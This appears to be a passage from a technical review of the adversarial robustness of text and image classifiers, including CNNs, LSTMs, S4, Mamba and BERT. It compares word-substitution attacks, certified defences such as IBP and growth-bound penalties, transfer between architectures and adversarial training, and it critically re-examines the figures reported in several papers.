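| SEM | 87.6 / 86.8 | 62.2 / 61.9 | 63.5 / 63.7 | 61.5 / 62.2 |
| ASCC | 84.8 / 84.3 | 74.0 / 74.2 | 75.5 / 76.8 | 74.5 / 75.5 |
| FTML | 88.1 / 87.2 | 81.1 / 79.0 | 81.4 / 79.2 | 81.1 / 78.8 |
| GBM | 90.2 / 89.6 | 76.3 / 76.8 | 76.6 / 77.8 | 84.3 / 84.3 |

Yahoo! Answers:

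| Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic algorithm | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6 / 74.7 | 6.8 / 12.2 | 7.2 / 9.6 | 4.9 / 6.5 |
| IBP | 63.1 / 54.3 | 54.9 / 47.3 | 54.9 / 47.6 | 54.8 / 47.0 |
| ATFL | 72.5 / 73.6 | 62.5 / 61.7 | 63.1 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 60.3 |
| SEM | 70.1 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 57.0 | 52.4 / 56.1 | 51.9 / 55.4 |
| ASCC | 69.0 / 70.7 | 58.4 / 61.7 | 59.6 / 62.3 | 58.5 / 61.9 |
| FTML | 69.4 / 71.4 | 65.1 / 67.8 | 65.1 / 67.8 | 65.0 / 67.8 |
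| GBM | 72.8 / 73.0 | 66.2 / 67.0 | 66.1 / 67.0 | 67.3 / 68.6 |

The GBM penalty greatly raised accuracy under attack, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. With 1,000 texts, the margin of error on each figure is between 2 and 3 points, so the penalised CNN's leads of 0.4 and 0.6 points over IBP on IMDB are too small to show a real difference. On IMDB, FTML did better than GBM under PWWS and the genetic algorithm for both architectures. The penalty's largest advantage was against PSO, and it may come from a difference in the attacks.

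The first five rows of each table are identical in the two papers, so Bouri and Saoud probably took them from the earlier one. Yang and colleagues define a single collection of synonym sets for the attacker. On their defended models, accuracy usually differs by only a point or two between the three attacks, as one would expect if the attacks all choose from the same words. Bouri and Saoud describe PSO as drawing its substitutes from HowNet, and in their own runs on IMDB, accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher under PSO than under the other two attacks. If their PSO chose from a different set of words, the defences in the PSO column weren't all tested against the same attack.

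The copied rows would also explain the small gains in clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues started training from pretrained word vectors, whereas Bouri and Saoud froze theirs. This could account for the half-point difference between the ordinary and the penalised CNN.

Under IBP, the BiLSTM scores about 8 points below the CNN on both datasets. With every other defence it matches or beats the CNN, except that it is 1 to 2 points behind with ATFL on Yahoo and FTML on IMDB. Recurrence by itself therefore doesn't seem to make a defended classifier much easier to break with synonym swaps.

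These figures also include the clean accuracies missing from the IMDB results of Jia and colleagues. After IBP training, the BiLSTM scored 77.6% on unaltered reviews, 4 points below the CNN, so about half of its deficit under attack was already present without an attack. On Yahoo, the clean gap of 8.8 points is larger than the gap under attack. Yang and colleagues found the same on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, where the gap was 9.5 points on clean text and 5.7 under PWWS. IBP training evidently makes the BiLSTM a worse classifier in general, which fits the explanation that its bounds are too loose during training.

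Bouri and Saoud also combined their penalty with BERT and report 90.6% accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews under TextFooler, an attack that takes its substitutes from the same kind of vector space as the genetic algorithm. Ordinary BERT scored 10.3%, and the best earlier defence in the comparison scored 84.4%. They feed BERT's outputs as frozen word vectors into a smaller network and apply the penalty only to that network. A single swap can change BERT's vectors for every word in the review, and M doesn't limit the size of that change.

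The same comparison gives 9.5% for SAFER, the smoothing method Ye and colleagues used to certify 87.4% of IMDB reviews. Both figures can be correct only if the attacker's synonyms or the classifier version differed. A ranking of defences under TextFooler is therefore weak evidence of their robustness to other synonym sets.

### S4 under attack

The S4 classifier did much worse than the other two with the same kind of penalty. Bouri and Saoud report these accuracies on IMDB, in percent:

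| Training | Clean | PWWS | PSO | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.1 | 0.2 | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| GBM | 87.6 | 49.4 | 42.6 | 52.6 |

Under PWWS, the penalised S4 model scores about 27 points below the penalised CNN and BiLSTM, and under PSO about 42 points below. TextFooler was not run on the GloVe versions of the CNN and BiLSTM. Without the penalty, PWWS succeeded on almost every review for all three architectures, so the undefended scores can't be used to rank them.

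The exception is PSO, where undefended S4 kept 32.2% accuracy, compared with 1.4% for the CNN and 0.3% for the BiLSTM. This gap is weak evidence that S4 resists the attack, because the CNN and BiLSTM figures probably come from the earlier paper, while the S4 figure is new. A PSO attack with a poorer choice of substitute words would leave more reviews correctly classified. The penalty also raised S4's accuracy by only 10 points under PSO, compared with 49 under each of the other attacks.

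S4 may have scored low for several reasons. The penalty may have been weaker for S4, since it reduced the sum of M by 43%, compared with 53% for the BiLSTM and 62% for the CNN. S4 may also be harder to make robust, or this penalty may suit it badly because it covers only one step of the recurrence. Bouri and Saoud tested no other defence on S4, so their results don't show which of these reasons apply. Training an S4 model with FTML would help to find out, because FTML acts only on the word vectors and works the same way for every architecture.

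### One step instead of the whole text

In the scalar model h_t = a h_(t-1) + x_t, with the state as output, the S4 penalty is 1 + a. Raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the penalty only from 1.90 to 1.99 but increases the gain over 200 words from 10 to 87, so the penalty barely discourages long memory.

With more than one state coordinate, the penalty can miss large effects after a single step. Suppose the input enters the second coordinate with weight 100, A moves that coordinate into the first at the next step, and the output is the first coordinate:

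A = [0 1; 0 0], B = (0, 100), C = (1, 0)

Here CB is 0 and CA is (0, 1), so the penalty is 1. But changing a word by 1 changes the next output by CAB, which is 100.

The definition of the growth bound matrix would allow F to be the map from all the words to the last output of an S4 layer, which would be a better choice. The entries of M are then the absolute values of the kernel entries, and their sum is the gain. S4 already computes this kernel when it trains in convolution form, so the penalty would add little computation. However, the penalty would directly discourage long memory, which could lower clean accuracy on texts where the early words matter.

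For the BiLSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix only for the last cell in each direction, since the classifier uses the final hidden states. All cells share the same weights, so reducing the bound at the last step also affects the earlier ones. But bounding the change over the whole text requires multiplying the one-step bounds together. In the invented cell above, multiplying 1.44 over 200 steps gives more than 10^31, even without the route through the cell state, which is useless as a bound because h_t can never change by more than 2.

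Bouri and Saoud claim in their introduction that GBM achieves 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than IBP. Both numbers match the BiLSTM's results under the PSO attack, where GBM has 84.3% and IBP 67.6%, but those results are accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. Bouri and Saoud don't report how many reviews their inequality can certify. IBP does produce certificates, so it has the advantage on certification.

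Covering a single step does make the method fast. On IMDB, one pass through the training data took the following times on the same type of graphics processor:

| Model | IBP | GBM |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 4 min 53 s | 25 s |
| CNN | 5 s | 2 s |

IBP has to carry intervals through up to 512 words in each direction, one after another, and took almost 60 times as long for the BiLSTM as for the CNN. With the GBM penalty, the BiLSTM took about 12 times as long as the CNN. Part of IBP's slowness may be due to the implementation. Jia and colleagues found that IBP slowed training by a factor of two to four, whereas here it slowed the BiLSTM by a factor of at least 11, since ordinary training can hardly be slower than training with an extra penalty.

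### Adding a penalty on curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method to second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. Their smooth growth bound tensor T is a three-way table with

|∂²F_i/∂x_j∂x_k| ≤ T_ijk for every permitted input x

The training loss is the ordinary loss plus β times the sum of M and γ times the sum of T. The corresponding guarantee is

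|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

Bouri and colleagues describe this as tighter certified robustness, but it can't be tighter. The first sum is already a valid limit on its own, and the second is never negative. Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the actual derivative at x instead of its maximum over all inputs. Take F = tanh, x = 2 and a change of up to 0.5 in either direction:

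| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| GBM | 0.50 |
| S-GBT | 0.60 |
| Derivative at x = 2, plus the curvature term | 0.13 |
| Largest actual change | 0.06 |

For the CNN, the new penalty contains little that the old one doesn't. The second derivative of ReLU is zero almost everywhere, so Bouri and colleagues use tanh instead, whose second derivative never exceeds 0.77. The tensor's entries are then

T_ijk = 0.77 × M_ij × M_ik

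and their sum for each filter is 0.77 times the square of that filter's row sum in M. Penalising T therefore means penalising the same weights again, with extra pressure on the filters that have the largest sums. For the LSTM, T does contain new information, such as how strongly the previous hidden state alters the effect of the current word. But it again covers only the last cell in each direction.

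Bouri and colleagues do not derive a tensor for S4. One step of S4 is linear, so every second derivative is zero and the extra penalty would vanish. The second-order method therefore adds nothing for S4, the architecture on which the first method did worst. The paper lists linear dynamics among the method's limitations.

The paper reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for the CNN on Yahoo, 23.4 points above GBM. This is again accuracy under PSO, and it can't refer to all texts, because the same CNN classifies only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly. Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives an estimate for all texts:

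| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Reported under PSO | Estimate for all texts | GBM under PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73 | 84.3 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 88.4 | 92.4 | 82 | 84.3 |
| CNN, Yahoo | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57 | 67.3 |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | 66.4 | 89.8 | 60 | 68.6 |

On this reading, the second-order penalty made the classifiers worse. The estimates under the other two attacks are also below GBM's, though only slightly for the BiLSTM on IMDB. This comparison assumes that GBM's figures refer to all texts. The description of the earlier experiment suggests they do, since it mentions a random sample of test texts and no selection of correctly classified ones. If Bouri and Saoud did select only correctly classified texts, GBM's 67.3% for the CNN on Yahoo would fall to 49%, and S-GBT would be ahead there. Yang and colleagues also describe a random sample, and their adversarially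 trained CNN with ATFL scored 62.5% under PSO on Yahoo, more than the 57% estimated for S-GBT.

The loss of clean accuracy is clearer. Compared with GBM, the CNN lost 10.8 points on IMDB and 9.5 on Yahoo, and the BiLSTM lost 1.2 and 6.6. The IMDB results under PWWS are also inconsistent. In the search over β and γ, the best BiLSTM kept 82.0% accuracy and the best CNN 86.1%, but the main results give 86.1% for the BiLSTM and 80.3% for the CNN.

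Bouri and colleagues argue that PSO finds combinations of swaps that reinforce each other, and that controlling curvature limits such combinations. That is plausible for a whole network, but a tensor for the last cell doesn't directly limit how a swap at word 5 interacts with one at word 50. Even without a curvature penalty, GBM's scores were already highest under PSO.

### Noise and hard limits on recurrence

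Adding random noise to the word vectors or the hidden state during training is a simpler way to regularise a recurrent network, and it does take account of the whole text. Suppose training adds independent noise with variance s² to every word in the scalar model. The last output then has variance

s² (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^398)

which is 5.3 s² for a = 0.9 and 49 s² for a = 0.99. For small noise, the average loss rises roughly in proportion to this variance, so training has a reason to reduce long memory that the one-step penalty doesn't provide. Noise also works for an LSTM without any bounds on its gates, and a noisy pass through the network takes about as long as a clean one.

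The weakness of training with random noise is that random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose changes that add up. Noise also rarely points towards a synonym. In 300 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 6% of its length along any particular direction, so noise as long as a word swap barely tests the model against that swap. Data augmentation with random synonyms does test real swaps, but it left Jia and colleagues' LSTM with only about half the accuracy under attack that IBP training did.

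Lipschitz-constrained designs put a hard limit on the recurrence instead of discouraging large values. In a plain recurrent network, h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b), one can divide W by a suitable number after every update so that its largest singular value never exceeds 0.9. If U amplifies by at most 1, moving every word vector by up to one unit can then move the final state by at most

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

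whatever the length of the text. Unlike the one-step matrices, this is a guarantee for the whole input, and the limits on gain in L2RU follow the same principle for layers like S4. With a limit on the final layer as well, it could certify individual answers.

As in the scalar model, a limit closer to 1 preserves more of the early text but weakens the guarantee in proportion, with the bound rising to 100 at a limit of 0.99. LSTMs are harder to constrain in this way because the effect of a changed forget gate grows with the size of the cell state. The design therefore has to limit the cell state as well as the recurrent weights, for example by making the input and forget gates add up to 1, as in the three-step example in the certification section.

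## Attack tests on trained text classifiers

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups ran the same attacks on LSTM, CNN and transformer classifiers that had no special defence. These comparisons are largely of historical interest and predate Mamba, but they directly test whether LSTMs are easier to fool than the other two.

### TextFooler on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses only the model's predicted label and confidence scores. It ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one lowers the correct label's score, then works down the list, skipping function words such as "the". For each word, it collects up to 50 near neighbours from word vectors designed for finding synonyms. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence too much according to a separate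 sentence-comparison model. If any remaining candidates change the predicted label, the attack uses the one of these that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

One negative review complained that characters in "contrived situations" were "totally" estranged from reality. Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" made the LSTM classify the review as positive.

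The LSTM had one bidirectional layer and used the same pretrained GloVe vectors as the CNN. BERT had 12 layers. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack on 1,000 texts per dataset, with the percentage of words changed in brackets.

| Dataset (average length) | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20 words) | 78.0 → 2.8 (14.3) | 80.7 → 3.1 (14.9) | 86.0 → 11.5 (16.7) |
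| AG News (43) | 91.5 → 1.5 (15.2) | 91.3 → 3.8 (18.6) | 94.2 → 12.5 (22.0) |
| Yelp reviews (152) | 93.8 → 1.1 (8.3) | 96.0 → 2.1 (10.6) | 97.0 → 6.6 (13.9) |
| IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0 (3.5) | 89.8 → 0.3 (5.1) | 90.9 → 13.6 (6.1) |
| Fake news (885) | 96.7 → 15.9 (11.0) | 94.0 → 16.4 (10.1) | 97.8 → 19.3 (11.7) |

The LSTM kept slightly more accuracy than the CNN on every dataset, although only the AG News gap is clearly larger than sampling error. BERT kept 3 to 13 points more than the LSTM. Most scores are close to zero because the attack could change as many words as it needed, so the share of words changed is more informative. In an IMDB review of average length, that share is about 8 words for the CNN, 11 for the LSTM and 13 for BERT. On the fake news dataset, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier but much harder to do the reverse, which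 made the scores higher regardless of architecture.

BERT's lead nearly disappeared on textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On the SNLI dataset, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. Two LSTM-based models, InferSent and ESIM, fell to 3.5% and 5.1%.

### PWWS and the order of CNNs and LSTMs

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It multiplies that reduction by a weight for the word's saliency, which is how much the probability falls when an "unknown word" marker replaces the word. It makes the swaps with the highest products first. PWWS can also replace a name with another of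 the same type, such as one place with another, which may change the facts in the text.

Ren and colleagues report these results for word-based models, in percent:

| Dataset and model | Before | After | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 86.6 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 96.0 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.0 | 53.0 | 35.1 |

Under PWWS, the recurrent models end up with lower accuracy than the CNNs, whereas under TextFooler they end up with higher accuracy. On Yahoo, most of the gap existed before the attack, and PWWS had to change more of the words to fool the LSTM than to fool the CNN. Studies of PWWS also disagree on the order. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that PWWS succeeded 88.95% of the time against a CNN and 84.09% of the time against a recurrent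 network.

Results differ far more between papers than between CNNs and LSTMs. In Bouri and Saoud's tables, undefended classifiers kept 7% (CNN) and 12% (BiLSTM) accuracy on Yahoo under PWWS, compared with more than 50% here. Those classifiers were also about 20 points less accurate on clean text. These results don't support any general ranking of the two architectures.

### Self-attention with and without pretraining

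BERT's advantage over the LSTM is more consistent, but architecture is not the only difference between them. BERT is also larger, splits words into pieces, and is pretrained on a huge amount of text. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) therefore added a three-layer BERT without pretraining as a control. They attacked this model, ordinary BERT, and a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer, using 100 Yelp reviews that all three classified correctly. Each attack could change only one word. The table gives the percentage of reviews on which each attack succeeded.

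| Word to replace, and replacement | LSTM | BERT without pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Any word, synonym from a list | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Word with lowest attention, any replacement | 16 | 32 | 11 |
| Word with highest attention, any replacement | 62 | 35 | 17 |
| Most influential word, any replacement | 79 | 53 | 52 |
| Most influential word, replacement that keeps the sentence vector similar | 78 | 53 | 50 |

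Hsieh and colleagues conclude that self-attentive models are consistently more robust, with or without pretraining. The third row is an exception, since the BERT without pretraining failed twice as often as the LSTM. In the last two rows, pretraining made almost no difference, so it can't explain the LSTM's higher failure rate there. With synonyms, the BERT without pretraining falls about halfway between the LSTM and the pretrained BERT. Part of the difference between the two BERTs may come from size, because the one without pretraining has a quarter as many layers. With only 100 reviews, the gap between 27% and 15% is also only about two standard errors.

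A bigger problem with the last two rows is that an attack that may insert any word can reverse the meaning of a review, in which case the changed answer is correct. The similarity constraint in the last row was meant to prevent this, but it allowed an edit that turned "a nice treat" into "ostensibly a nice treat". When people labelled the texts from this attack, they gave the original label to 52.1% of those made for the LSTM and 68.8% of those made for BERT. With two labels, guessing would match the original about 50% of the time.

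If we count only the successful attacks on which people kept the original label, the LSTM's failure rate falls from 78% to about 41% and BERT's from 50% to about 34%, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to about 6. This correction is rough because Hsieh and colleagues give no human score for the unaltered reviews. The attacks that choose words by attention are also hard to compare between the two models. In the LSTM, the attention weights directly determine how much each word's state contributes to the final vector, whereas the attack on BERT used weights from the first layer, which has eleven more layers above it.

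On MultiNLI, an entailment dataset that covers more varied kinds of text than SNLI, the synonym attack succeeded on 63% of examples for the LSTM and 56% for BERT. The unrestricted attack on the most influential word succeeded on 95% for the LSTM and 75% for BERT. Hsieh and colleagues left out the control because it couldn't reach a satisfactory accuracy without pretraining, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to pretraining and how much to architecture.

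### The theoretical argument for attention

Hsieh and colleagues also offer a reason why attention might be more robust. In a single attention layer, position i scores word j as

s_ij = x_i^T W_Q W_K^T x_j

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. If the attacker changes word k by Δ, only one of the scores at any other position i changes, by x_i^T W_Q W_K^T Δ. Suppose the word vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and Δ has length at most δ. Then the average size of the change is at most

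‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ δ / √d

For d = 300, the factor 1/√d is about 0.06, so the attention weight on the altered word barely changes at most positions. In a plain recurrent network, however, every state after the altered word changes.

This comparison uses the size of the changes in one architecture but their number in the other. All later states of a recurrent network may change and still differ only slightly, because the effect can shrink at every step. The theorem also covers only the attention scores, not the altered word's value vector, which changes too. Real word vectors aren't uniformly distributed either, since related words cluster.

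The measurements in the same paper partly support the theory. After a one-word change, BERT's first-layer vectors changed at only a few positions, but the change spread across the whole text in later layers. The average relative change was 0.56 for BERT and 0.83 for the LSTM. However, these measurements used the pretrained BERT, so the difference could come from pretraining.

### Transfer between architectures

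Researchers can also look for a weakness specific to recurrence by making adversarial texts for one model and testing them on another. If the hidden state were the main reason an LSTM fails, texts made for the LSTM should reduce a CNN's accuracy only slightly.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran this test on 63 models in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. The table gives the percentage of PWWS texts from AG News that fooled the second model. The BERT family here includes the variants RoBERTa and ALBERT.

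| Made for | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45 | 39 | 35 | 19 |
| BiLSTM | 39 | 42 | 34 | 18 |
| CNN | 34 | 33 | 44 | 17 |
| BERT family | 36 | 35 | 35 | 40 |

Adversarial texts made for one LSTM fooled other LSTMs 45% of the time and CNNs 35% of the time, and the rates were almost the same in the reverse direction. So most of what transfers between LSTMs also transfers to CNNs, and it probably depends more on words that both have learned to rely on than on the LSTM's hidden state. Yuan and colleagues also found word replacement rules that produced texts that fooled all 63 models.

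The BERT models resisted adversarial texts made for the other models, but Yuan and colleagues point to pretraining and sub-word tokens as likely reasons. They also changed one factor at a time and compared the transfer rate with the rate between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights. On AG News under PWWS, changing the tokenisation lowered the rate by 29 points, changing the architecture by 20, the word vectors by 9 and the number of layers by 7. The order was the same on a second dataset and under a genetic algorithm, though the genetic algorithm's differences were all below 5 points.

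Pretraining also seems to protect models that aren't transformers. Some of the LSTMs and CNNs took their word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model. Texts made to fool models with randomly initialised word vectors also fooled 46% of other such models, 32% of the ELMo models and 17% of the BERT family. ELMo also uses the characters of each word, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining.

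TextFooler's texts transferred less well on IMDB. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of those made for the LSTM, and the LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of those made for BERT. The largest effect was on the CNN, whose accuracy fell to 74.9% on texts made for the LSTM. One likely reason is that TextFooler stops changing a text as soon as its target model misclassifies it, so that model often misclassifies the text only by a small margin. On SNLI, where sentences are much shorter, accuracy on transferred texts was between 49% and 68%.

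With substitutes from HowNet, the direction of transfer depended on the dataset. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives the following accuracies for texts found by particle swarm optimisation:

| Dataset | BERT on texts made for the BiLSTM | BiLSTM on texts made for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 80.7 | 82.9 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.5 | 63.4 |
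| SNLI | 61.4 | 51.6 |

A different search algorithm lowered all six figures by 2 to 5 points, so the figures depend on the search as well as on the models.

Attacks other than word substitution also transfer between CNNs and LSTMs. *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) tested models that answer questions about film plots, with attacks such as adding a distracting sentence to the end of the plot. In one attack, the LSTM's accuracy was 22.1% on texts optimised against the CNN and 23.2% on texts optimised against the LSTM. The LSTMs did much better than the CNNs under all the attacks, even though a left-to-right LSTM reads a sentence added at the end last.

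### Typos, random noise and byte-level models

Random changes are a much weaker test than changes chosen by an attack, so a model can cope well with ordinary typos and still be easy to attack. Hsieh and colleagues found that replacing a random word with another random word fooled each of their models only about 1% of the time on Yelp reviews. On MultiNLI it fooled the LSTM 17.8% of the time and BERT 9.2%, still far less often than changes chosen by any of their attacks. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler change its usual share of words but at random positions, BERT kept 80.8% accuracy on AG News, compared with 12.5% when the attack chose the positions.

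Much of the early work on typos concerned machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk reported in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that artificial noise and natural errors both cause translation systems to fail. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that adding artificial typos to the training data recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the loss that natural spelling errors caused in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of noisy online comments. Robustness to typos thus depends partly on whether the training data contained similar ones.

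Hsieh and colleagues replaced one random word in each sentence with a common misspelling. The BLEU score of an LSTM translation system fell by nearly half, from 25.1 to 13.4, while a transformer's fell by about a quarter, from 34.9 to 26.0. But they trained the LSTM themselves on 453,000 sentence pairs and downloaded a public pretrained transformer, so the training data may account for some of the difference.

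In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells selected words, reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for word-based LSTMs and 48% for character-based CNNs across eight datasets. The difference isn't good evidence against recurrence, because a misspelled word is usually unknown to a word-based model, while a character-based model still receives most of its letters. The two averages also come from different versions of the attack. Under PWWS, which substitutes correctly spelled words, Ren and colleagues found almost no difference on AG News between a character-based CNN (56.3% accuracy) and a word-based one (56.7%).

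The same problem arises with byte-level state space models such as MambaByte, a version of Mamba that reads bytes instead of tokens. Swapping two letters changes two of MambaByte's inputs, but in a model with sub-word tokens it may replace one common token with several rare ones. Comparing MambaByte with a token-based Mamba under noise would test the effect of tokenisation, because both models are recurrent. A test of the architecture would need to compare MambaByte with a byte-level transformer trained in the same way. Dropped or repeated letters would be especially useful in that comparison because they shift all later bytes, as an inserted word shifts all later words.

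The clearest results for state space classifiers under word substitution come from Bouri and Saoud (2025), whose penalised S4 did much worse than their CNN and BiLSTM. To their knowledge, theirs was the first study of S4's robustness in text classification, and they left Mamba to future work.

### Large differences between transformers

Attack success rates can vary widely among transformers. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, attacked BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a transformer that answers by generating text. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, a success rate of 93.75%. The reported success rate against RoBERTa and Flan-T5 was 0%.

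The gap of 94 points between BERT and RoBERTa is too large to attribute to pretraining without checking the set-up. Pretraining is the main difference between the two models, which have nearly the same architecture, and Yuan and colleagues found that members of the BERT family with more pretraining data were harder to fool with transferred texts. However, an accuracy of 48% before any attack is very low for BERT, which scored between 86% and 98% on the five classification datasets of Jin and colleagues. With two equally common labels, 48% would be no better than guessing. A success rate of exactly zero is also suspicious, because an attack would never succeed against a classifier that gives every text the same label.

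### Controls for a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train models with similar numbers of parameters on the same texts, and either pretrain all of them on the same data or pretrain none. Training every model from scratch is simpler, but the failed control on MultiNLI shows that this can produce transformers too weak to compare. Among language models, the Mamba and Pythia families are more closely matched because they were pretrained on the same text.

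The models should also split text into tokens the same way. Otherwise a single typo or synonym may change one token in one model and four in another.

The attack needs the same synonym sets, limit on changed words and query limit for each model. On IMDB, TextFooler used an average of 666 queries per text against the LSTM and 1,134 against BERT. A limit of 700 queries would probably have stopped more of the attacks on BERT than on the LSTM and made BERT's lead look larger. Reporting accuracy at several query limits would show whether the models' ranking depends on the limit. It would also help to attack only texts that every model classifies correctly, as Hsieh and colleagues did, and to have people check that the altered texts keep their labels.

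Testing one trained model per architecture isn't enough to compare the architectures' robustness. Yuan and colleagues found that texts that fooled one LSTM fooled other LSTMs less than half the time.

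## Controlled experiments with images read as sequences

Most of these controls are easier to arrange with images than with text. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels. Laying its rows end to end gives a sequence of 1,024 tokens, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A sequence model can process these tokens as it would a text of 1,024 words, and then predict the class.

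When images are read as sequences, every input has the same length, no tokeniser is needed, and researchers can train all the models from scratch on the same data. Changing the brightness of each pixel by 3% leaves the picture recognisable, so researchers don't have to decide which words count as synonyms. Pixel values are continuous, which makes adversarial training computationally practical. Researchers can also choose which pixels to change, and so test directly whether early or late positions are more vulnerable to attack.

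The set-up has two drawbacks for questions about text. Vertically adjacent pixels are 32 steps apart in the sequence, so the model has to remember a whole row to follow an edge downwards. The usual attack also makes small changes at all 1,024 positions, which is the case the gain describes, while a word substitution attack makes large changes at a few positions.

### Five state space models under adversarial training

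Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, compared five designs: S4, Mamba, DSS, S5 and Mega. DSS simplifies S4 by making the matrix A diagonal. In S5, all coordinates of a token's vector feed one shared state instead of separate ones. Mega applies a simple moving-average recurrence and then an attention layer. On CIFAR-10, each network had four layers and token vectors of length 128, and averaged its outputs over all positions before predicting a class.

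The networks had equal depth and width but differed in other respects. Each S4 and DSS block contains a linear layer and two nonlinear functions besides the recurrence, while the S5 block has only the recurrence and a normalisation step. Mega's block has attention and two further linear layers, so a difference between Mega and S4 may not come from attention.

The attacker could change every colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The basic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves any value that exceeds the limit back to it. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps. Qi and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks.

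They also trained networks with PGD-10, in two main ways. PGD training minimises the loss on the attacked images. TRADES minimises the loss on the unaltered images plus a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for each image and its attacked version. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent. Each cell for the two training methods gives accuracy on clean images, under PGD-10 and under AutoAttack, in that order.

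| Model | Clean, ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 64.7 / 36.2 / 30.9 | 63.9 / 36.0 / 30.6 |
| DSS | 76.0 | 64.9 / 37.3 / 31.7 | 65.1 / 37.4 / 32.6 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 53.9 / 31.5 / 28.9 | 57.7 / 31.3 / 26.6 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 72.5 / 40.5 / 25.8 | 71.0 / 43.7 / 37.5 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 58.7 / 36.0 / 33.1 | 60.9 / 34.8 / 29.9 |

After ordinary training, every model's accuracy was below 1% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training raised this to between 26% and 38% but lowered clean accuracy. S4 lost 14 points with PGD training, and Mega lost between 6 and 7.

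Qi and colleagues conclude that pure state space models struggle to benefit from adversarial training and that attention helps. They write that Mega has the highest accuracy after adversarial training under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. This is true under PGD-10, but under AutoAttack it depends on the training method. With PGD training, Mega comes last of the five models, more than 7 points behind Mamba and 5 behind S4. It leads by 5 points with TRADES, but by only 2 with FreeAT and YOPO, two faster forms of adversarial training.

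Qi and colleagues' statement that Mamba's token-dependent update rule doesn't help is also less certain than it sounds. Under AutoAttack, Mamba ranks first after PGD training, fourth after TRADES and last after the two faster training methods. They give one figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The PGD-trained Mega loses 15 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD-10, while the other four models lose between 3 and 6. This larger drop suggests that Mega learned to withstand the particular attack it was trained on, perhaps because its gradients stopped pointing towards changes that cause errors. The same problem was much worse for S4 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3. After PGD training, S4 correctly classified 99.9% of the digits attacked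 with PGD-10, but only 0.3% of those attacked with AutoAttack and 53.3% of the unaltered ones.

Accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. But PGD-10 always returned its altered image, and the network had apparently learned to predict the label from the alteration. Qi and colleagues suggest that digits contain so little information that PGD training makes the network fit misleading features.

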